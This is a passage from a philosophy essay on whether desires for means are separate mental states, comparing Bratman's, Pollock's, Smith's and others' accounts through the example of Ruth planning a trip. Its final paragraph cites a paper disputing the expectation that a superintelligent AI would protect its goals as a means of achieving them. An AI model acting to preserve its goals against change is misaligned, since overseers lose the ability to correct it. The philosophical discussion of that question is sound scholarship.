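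He adds that people who are bad at this can adopt a more specific policy, such as writing 2,000 words of a novel each week. Bratman's theory can easily allow for this, since such a policy is much like an intention with a tighter schedule. However, Tenenbaum doesn't think a theory of rationality needs intentions about the future. Someone baking a cake already has reason to buy eggs and to turn down an invitation that would take all afternoon, simply because baking takes time and has parts. If he is right, both Bratman and Pollock have added a state to explain what already follows from pursuing any long action. His view is less natural for Ruth in the weeks before her trip, when she has decided to go but has not yet done anything about it.

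### An intention with a priority

A defender of Bratman could give each intention a number. Ruth's intention to get a ticket would then include what the ticket is for, how much she would lose without it (15, because she could still drive) and how likely she is to miss it if she waits. With this information, she could refuse a fare of 40, and she could have lunch before buying the ticket, or skip lunch if the seats were selling fast.

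Robert Audi's older account connects intention to strength of desire more simply. According to Mintoff's *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?* (2002), it implies that someone who adopts an intention to mow a lawn comes to want to mow it more than anything else. This is too strong for Ruth's case, because she can intend to buy a ticket this week and still prefer to have lunch at noon on Tuesday.

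An intention with a separate priority fits her better, and it would do nearly everything that an instrumental desire does. For a designer, the two may differ only in name. Cariani similarly thinks that whether intentions reduce to beliefs and desires is "of little or no importance" for artificial agents, because intentions have a special role in the design whatever they consist of.

But intentions aren't quite the same as instrumental desires, because intentions have to be consistent and desires don't. Bratman gives an example in which he is ambidextrous and plays two video games at once, one with each hand, trying to hit a target in each. Hitting either target earns a reward, but he knows the games are linked so that both shut down if he is about to hit both targets. Both shots are difficult, so it makes sense to try for both to improve his chances of hitting one. He can't consistently intend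 to hit both targets, and he has no more reason to intend to hit one than the other. Yet if he hits the first target, he surely hits it intentionally.

Ruth could be in the same position. Suppose every flight is full and she joins two waiting lists, knowing that the airline will give her only one seat. She checks both lists every morning. Pollock can say that she wants each seat, but Bratman can't say that she intends to get each one, with or without a priority.

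His reply is that a person who does something intentionally must intend *something*, but not necessarily that very thing. Ruth intends to get a seat on one flight or the other, and this intention leads her to check both lists. The reply works, but it means that an intention can guide her towards a particular seat that she doesn't intend to get. Pollock's description is simpler in this case, but it requires an extra kind of state in every other case.

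### A criticism from reinforcement learning

In July 2026, David Barack and Daniel Burnston presented a different objection to Bratman at the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology's meeting in Utrecht. Their abstract, *Plans, Planning, and Intention*, attributes to him the claims that forming an intention ends deliberation and comes before planning, and that it turns the agent from reasoning about ends to reasoning about means. They argue that reinforcement learning, a widely used theory of how agents learn from the results of their choices, counts against both claims.

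In the simplest version of that theory, an agent chooses, sees what happens and adjusts its expectations if the result is better or worse than expected. In the "model-based" version, it also learns how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another. It can then imagine a series of actions before taking the first. Barack and Burnston propose that planning just is this "simulation of outcomes from future decisions using a model of the environment".

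Their evidence comes from experiments in which people choose in two stages. In an example with invented figures, the left button opens a blue door seven times in ten and a red door otherwise, and the right button does the reverse. The best choice behind the blue door wins a prize with probability 0.6, and the best choice behind the red door with probability 0.3.

left: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.51

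right: 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.39

A person who plans should press the left button. If the chance of winning behind the red door then rises to 0.8, the left button is worth 0.66 and the right 0.74, so the person should switch to the right. According to Barack and Burnston, experiments often find that people's first choices depend in this way on what they expect at the second stage. If so, people consider their later steps while they are still deciding, and choose ends and means together.

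Pollock doesn't make the first claim. Ruth works out how to fly and how to drive before she intends to do either, and she compares the two plans by their expected value, much as the simulation does. The second part of the criticism affects him more. His agent adopts a goal first and then looks for means, though it may later find that no plan for the goal is worth adopting. And if the agent had simulated every step down to the payment, there would be no planning left for an instrumental desire to start.

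The best reply for both Pollock and Bratman is that the experiments leave out the situation that intentions are for. A person with two buttons can consider everything that might happen and act at once. Ruth can't simulate her choice of flight before she has seen the timetable, and once she has decided to fly, she must keep to that decision for three weeks while she thinks about other things. Cariani quotes Pollack and Marc Ringuette's remark that a separate filter may be redundant if deliberation is extremely simple. Deliberation in the experiments is that simple, so even a convinced follower of Bratman wouldn't expect intentions to make much difference.

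Bratman also has less to give up than the criticism suggests. In the 1988 design, means-end reasoning produces the options that deliberation then weighs, so an agent considers means both before and after it forms an intention. For example, an agent that has decided to fly somewhere must then work out how to do it. Barack and Burnston use "planning" for the thinking that leads to a decision, whereas Bratman uses it mainly for settling on a course of action and working out its details, so part of the disagreement is verbal.

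Nobody can simulate everything, but reinforcement learning can group small actions into larger units, called options, so that a person can choose to get a drink without considering every angle of the arm. Pollock would accept large steps, which his own plans contain, but he would object to searching for the best series of them, since *Rational decision-making in resource-bounded agents* argues that a realistic agent can't aim at optimal plans. But an agent that picks a large unit such as "fly to Los Angeles" and keeps to it while working out the details already has something very like an intention.

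### Observations that would separate the views

Experimenters could pay people to complete a task in several steps and, partway through, offer them a different reward for leaving. If Pollock is right, people should leave whenever the offer is worth even slightly more to them than finishing the task. If Bratman is right, they should ignore offers that are only slightly better, often without comparing the amounts. The experimenters would also need a second group that chooses between the same two options before starting either, because some people may stay just to avoid the trouble of switching.

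Experimenters could also vary the prize while keeping the plan the same. If people offered a larger prize think more often about an unfinished step, a bare intention can't explain the difference. An instrumental desire could, but so could an intention with a priority.

Separating those two accounts would require finding people who still intend to do something but no longer feel much desire for anything, as can happen in severe apathy. Suppose such a person has decided to visit a friend, remembers the decision and sincerely says the trip is still on. If they notice without prompting that they need a ticket, and work out how to get one as reliably as anyone else, the intention is enough. If they can explain exactly what the plan requires but do nothing about the ticket until someone reminds them, Pollock was right to add a desire.

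## Whether an instrumental desire is a separate mental state

On Bratman's theory, Ruth needs no desire for a ticket because she has already decided to fly. Followers of Hume don't add a separate desire either, because they think that wanting to see her friend and believing that she needs a ticket to get there together amount to wanting a ticket.

### Smith's reduction

Hume observed that a man who exercises will say he does it for his health, and that he wants health because sickness is painful. If you ask why he hates pain, he can't give a reason. Michael Smith's *Instrumental Desires, Instrumental Rationality* (2004) starts from this example. Smith calls a desire instrumental if a non-instrumental desire and a belief about means explain it, and he argues that it is "nothing over and above" that desire and belief. On this view, the man's desire to exercise consists of his desire to avoid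 pain and his belief that exercise will help, rather than being a third mental state.

Smith adds that the desire and the belief must be suitably related. If Ruth wants to see her friend and knows that an airline is selling cheap seats to Los Angeles, but hasn't connected the two, she doesn't yet want one of the seats.

Smith's definition is wider than Pollock's because it doesn't mention plans. Suppose pilots are on strike and Ruth wants them to go back to work so that she can fly. Her wish is instrumental in Smith's sense, although she can do nothing about the strike. For Pollock, the end of the strike is a condition she can only wait for, like the host's offer of candy. Smith could therefore be right about wishes like Ruth's and wrong about the desires that come from adopting a plan.

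His main argument is that instrumental desires vanish as soon as the agent loses the desire for the end or the belief about the means. He asks why Ruth's desire for a ticket would disappear along with her desire to see her friend if the second had merely *caused* the first some time ago. Cox (2020), in *Constitutivism about Instrumental Desire and Introspective Belief*, replies that some causes have to keep operating, as a light stays on only while the switch is on. Cox still prefers the reduction, because anyone who thinks the desires are separate must also assume that one keeps depending on the other. If they were separate, he would also expect this dependence to fail sometimes and leave "stray" instrumental desires behind, and he says that nobody has observed any.

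Pollock has a good reason to add the assumption, since an agent that went on wanting tickets for cancelled trips would waste its time.

Pruss (2010) argues from inertia that an instrumental desire is not a separate mental state. His premise is that someone who has an instrumental desire for a thing must believe that the thing is a means to something they desire. The instrumental desire therefore ends as soon as the belief does, whereas we would expect a separate state to be able to last a little longer. But the premise may only reflect how we use the word "instrumental". If Ruth went on wanting a ticket for a minute after losing the belief, we would have to stop *calling* her desire instrumental, but she would still have it.

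Another argument, which Pruss credits to Mark Murphy, is that we use desires to explain actions, and Ruth's desire to see her friend, together with her belief about tickets, already explains why she buys a ticket. Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, similarly holds that the only mental states action requires are a desire and a suitable belief about means. Cox adds that a mind without separate instrumental desires is more efficient because it has fewer states to maintain.

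Not storing instrumental desires saves memory but takes more time. Whenever Ruth passed a travel agent, she would have to work out again that a ticket would get her on a flight, that the flight would get her to Los Angeles, and that her friend lives there. If she stored the conclusion "get a ticket", she could skip these steps. Since Pollock's agent is short of time as well as memory, efficiency doesn't clearly favour either side.

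### Chan's denial

Smith accepts that Ruth wants a ticket and explains what that desire consists of. David Chan went further in 2004 and argued that there are no "extrinsic" desires, meaning desires for something only because it may secure something else. In Chan's view, to desire a thing is partly to see it as desirable in some way. He argued that extrinsic desires would have no role of their own in moving people to act and aren't needed for anything else. On his account, an intention moves Ruth to get a ticket, not an extrinsic desire.

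Chan's proposal fits the ticket case well. Ruth sees nothing attractive in the ticket, and "I'm going to get a ticket" describes her state at least as well as "I want a ticket". But the proposal fits the strike case badly, because she can't intend that the pilots go back to work, yet she surely wants them to. Smith allows for such cases, noting that only some beliefs about means concern actions the agent could perform. Pollock's instrumental desires mostly concern things the agent can bring about, so Chan's proposal is a closer rival to his account than Smith's is.

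### From thirst to the coin slot

Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that many desires are "motivated", meaning that we arrive at them by deciding or deliberating. Others, such as hunger, simply come over us. If a hungry man finds nothing appetising in the refrigerator and wants to go shopping, his hunger motivates the new desire, and we can ask for his reasons for it as we can for an action.

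This may not support a separate state, because Nagel also thought that we can say someone wants a goal simply because he is pursuing it, whatever moved him to pursue it. Such a desire may have done nothing to cause the pursuit. Pollock needs Ruth's desire for a ticket to send her back to her unfinished plan, and it couldn't do that if it were a desire of this kind.

Nagel also asked how thirst can make someone put a coin in a slot. The thirsty person has to know about money and vending machines, but Nagel thought that this knowledge still leaves open how it combines with thirst to produce the action. Finlay, in *Motivation to the Means*, sets out three possible answers:

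- The desire for a soda, guided by the belief, moves the person to insert the coin.
- The desire and the belief produce a separate desire to insert the coin, and this moves the person.
- The person already has a general desire to take the means to whatever they want.

Pollock's answer resembles the second, except that the agent has to adopt a plan before the new desire appears.

Nagel and the philosopher Christine Korsgaard object that, on all three answers, people take the means to their ends only by an accident of human psychology. Korsgaard imagines a being that can work out the means to its ends but isn't moved to take them. One can also imagine a being whose thirst moves it to do things it thinks will leave it thirstier. Since people aren't like this, Nagel and Korsgaard conclude that people can be moved by recognising a reason to take the means, and not only by desire.

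Finlay replies that Korsgaard's being is impossible, because to desire something is to have some motivation towards making it so, and a means is just a way of making it so. Motivation towards the end is therefore motivation towards the means. Inserting a coin seems remote from thirst only because of how we describe it. If you asked the person at the machine what they were doing, they would probably say they were getting a drink. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a simpler theory along the same lines, on which wanting a mango is being disposed to do whatever you think will get you one, such as going to the fridge or the store, or asking a friend.

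Finlay allows that a desire may motivate someone only in thought, without leading them to act. His example is Jason, who secretly desires his brother's wife but never acts on it. When Jason considers a job abroad, it briefly occurs to him that he would see less of her, and he counts this against the job before recoiling from the thought. Finlay regards weighing the job this way as a small step towards what Jason desires. He can therefore accept that desiring an end always does *something* to promote it, and he concludes that no separate desire for the means is necessary.

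Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, thinks that explaining action by desire and belief alone leaves out the will. On the first warm day of term, a teacher may want to go to the beach although he has a class to teach. Wanting to go doesn't settle what he does, because he still has to choose. He may choose the beach without believing that its pleasures give him any reason to skip the class. He may then be very good at finding the means, as people can be when they procrastinate.

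Wallace holds that to choose is to commit oneself to a plan, which may be sketchy or detailed. This is very close to what Pollock calls plan adoption. Finlay also allows for choice, since he counts forming an intention among the things a desire can lead a person to do. Wallace and Finlay disagree about whether choosing adds anything to desire, and the best way to find out is to look at cases in which a person's choices don't match their desires.

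### Feeling no pull towards the means

Suppose Ruth's brother Sam wants to be fit and knows that running would make him fit, but feels no pull towards running. If desires for means are separate states, we can easily describe this by saying that Sam's reasoning should have given him a desire to run but didn't.

A defender of the reduction can say that Sam has never connected the two thoughts. Or Sam may want to run without *feeling* anything, since many desires are not feelings. Or he may dislike running more than he wants to be fit. Finlay mentions someone who wants a soda but has only commemorative coins and prefers to keep them. This person still wants the soda and may look for another way to get one. Similarly, Sam might gladly get fit by dancing. If he wouldn't do even something easy to get fit, Finlay could plausibly say that he doesn't want to be fit and only thinks it would be good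 for him.

If Sam *has* connected the two thoughts, the reduction has a problem with its "suitable relation". According to Cox, the relation could mean that the desire and the belief are in a position to move Sam. But that might be true even if they don't move him, and the reduction would then wrongly imply that he wants to run. Or the relation could mean that they have already moved him. But part of being moved in this way is coming to want to run, so Smith's explanation would include the desire he wanted to explain.

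### Forgetting what the means was for

On Monday, Ruth decides to phone her neighbour Maya before the weekend and ask her to feed the cat. On Wednesday, she remembers that she wants to phone Maya but not why. She dials, gets no answer, and looks up Maya's work number. Her desire to phone starts further planning even though she has no end in mind.

It also makes her less flexible. If Maya's husband answers and mentions that he'll be at home all weekend, Ruth won't realise that he could feed the cat. She would have asked him at once on Monday, but on Wednesday whatever is guiding her is directed at speaking to Maya, not at getting the cat fed.

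A follower of Smith can reply that Ruth has only failed to *recall* her reason. She still wants someone to feed the cat, and the connection with Maya is still somewhere in her memory, which is why she will say "of course!" when she next sees the cat. This may well be right, but the follower must still explain how a desire and a belief can lead her to the phone without her thinking of the cat. It is simpler to suppose that on Monday she stored the conclusion of her reasoning as well as the reasons.

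Alternatively, Ruth may now want to phone because she believes she had *some* good reason to, and she wants to do what she had good reason to do. But then her desire on Wednesday consists of a different desire and belief from her desire on Monday, which is odd because she has kept the same errand in mind throughout.

Critics of the reduction also point to people who lose their belief about the means but keep the desire for a while. Suppose Ruth wants to visit a bookshop because it sells old maps, and a colleague tells her that it has stopped selling them. An hour later, she may still say she wants to go there on Saturday, even though she would say, if asked about maps, that the shop no longer has any. She'll drop the idea as soon as she connects the news with her plan, so she hasn't come to want the visit for its own sake.

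This looks like one of the stray desires that Cox says nobody has observed, and it seems quite common. Such desires may be hard to notice because they usually disappear as soon as anyone asks about them. Chan could say that the surviving state is an intention to visit the shop, but he would then agree that *something* separate survives.

### Two ways to get there

Suppose the fare is 35, which makes flying and driving equally good on the earlier figures, and Ruth picks flying for no particular reason. She now wants a ticket and doesn't want the oil change she would need for the drive. But she wants to see her friend just as much as before, and she still believes either journey would get her there. The desire and belief behind the ticket are like those behind the oil change, so on Smith's account it seems she should want both or neither.

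Ruth has now adopted a plan, and she wants what it requires, as Pollock's account predicts. Finlay says that a desire, like a current of water, takes the path of least resistance, but this does not explain her desire, because the two paths here offer the same resistance.

Someone who accepts the reduction could say that Ruth still wants the oil change in a weak sense, because she would book one if the flight sold out. But meanwhile this supposed desire has no effect. She looks up flights and doesn't look up garages or compare their prices.

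A better reply is that Ruth's decision changes her beliefs about means. An oil change will help her see her friend only if she drives. Before she decided, she might have thought she was as likely to drive as not, and now she thinks she is very unlikely to. On this reply, she wants the oil change less because she is less confident that it will help, as the reduction implies.

This is probably true, but Ruth thinks she won't drive only because she has *decided* to fly. The reply therefore uses her decision to explain why she wants a ticket and not an oil change. A follower of Smith could make this explicit by adding an intention to the reduction:

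wanting X as part of a plan = intending to carry out the plan + believing that it requires X

This handles the tie and, like Pollock's account, makes adopting a plan the source of the desire. But it loses much of the simplicity that made Smith's view attractive, unless intentions themselves consist of desires and beliefs, which Bratman denies.

It also doesn't help with the call to Maya. On Wednesday, Ruth has forgotten that the call was part of a plan to have someone feed the cat, so she can't be phoning because she has that plan in mind. She has only the wish, or the intention, to phone Maya. The tie between flying and driving is therefore good evidence that instrumental desires come from plans, and Ruth's call is good evidence that the agent stores them separately from those plans. But both cases fit Chan's view as well as they fit Pollock's, since Chan could say that the stored state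 is an intention to get a ticket or to phone Maya.

### Whether rationality requires it

Even if Ruth's desire for a ticket is a separate state, it doesn't follow that she would be irrational without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines instrumental rationality as adopting suitable means to one's ends. Philosophers often express part of this as a rule against a certain combination of states:

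do not (intend the end, believe that the means is necessary, and fail to intend the means)

Ruth can follow this rule by getting a ticket or by giving up her trip, and the rule doesn't favour either. So if a man intends to poison his neighbour, the rule doesn't imply that he ought to buy poison, because he can also follow it by dropping his plan, which is what he should do.

The rule applies only to means the agent believes are necessary. While Ruth could still fly or drive, neither a ticket nor an oil change was necessary for seeing her friend. A ticket became necessary for her plan when she decided to fly.

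Smith thinks instrumental rationality is a matter of coherence between a person's non-instrumental desires and their beliefs about means, and that it is a mistake to treat it as a condition on intentions. In an earlier paper, he compared someone who fails to derive a desire for the means with someone who believes *p* and that if *p* then *q*, but doesn't believe *q*.

Edward Harcourt replied to Smith in their symposium, *Instrumental desires, instrumental rationality*. He argues that the incoherence is an illusion, because it depends on the false assumption that people desire everything they know to be true of what they desire. Ruth knows that her visit will be expensive, but she doesn't desire the expense. Harcourt also says that failing to want a necessary means can be rational when the person knows that the end is impossible. For example, someone may wish they had heard Mozart play without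 wishing they had been born in the eighteenth century.

Wallace also denies that people are required to take the means to ends they merely desire. This seems right, and it agrees with Bratman's view that means-end coherence is a standard for intentions, not desires. It also fits Pollock's account, in which an agent acquires instrumental desires only for plans it has adopted.

Views about what rationality requires don't depend on views about whether an instrumental desire is a separate mental state. Smith rejects a separate desire for the means but accepts that rationality requires coherence. Finlay rejects both, since he thinks a desire leads people towards the means by its own nature, without a norm. An engineer could build a separate desire into a machine just because it made the machine work better, without taking a view on what rationality requires.

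One common argument for Smith's reduction mistakenly treats the two questions as one. Cox presents it with the example of Jane, who wants to stay healthy and believes that exercise will keep her healthy. If she is fully rational, she must want to exercise. The conclusion is that her wanting to exercise consists in her desire to stay healthy, her belief about exercise, and her being rational.

Cox replies that "fully rational" can mean two things. If it means that Jane *does* what rationality requires, then wanting to exercise is part of what makes her rational, so it can't consist in her being rational. Cox compares this with paying a tax by the legal deadline, which is part of what makes you law-abiding but doesn't consist even partly in your being law-abiding. If "fully rational" means only that Jane is *disposed* to do what rationality requires, the disposition could fail, and she might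 not want to exercise. Either way, a rule that she should want to exercise can't show what wanting to exercise consists of.

According to *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, philosophers who accept requirements of coherence almost always include the instrumental one. It is less clear why coherence should matter. *Structural rationality and the separateness of requirements* (2026) suggests that such requirements may not matter on their own but may become attractive as part of a wider theory that also covers, for example, how people should respond to evidence. In Ruth's case, it seems odd to care whether her plan and her ticket match without also caring whether the trip is worth taking.

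*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. The paper responds to people who expect a superintelligent AI to protect its goals as a means of achieving them. The rule above supports the paper's conclusion, because an agent that has given up a goal can't break the rule by failing to take the means to it. The rule likewise gives Ruth no reason to stick to her plan for three weeks.
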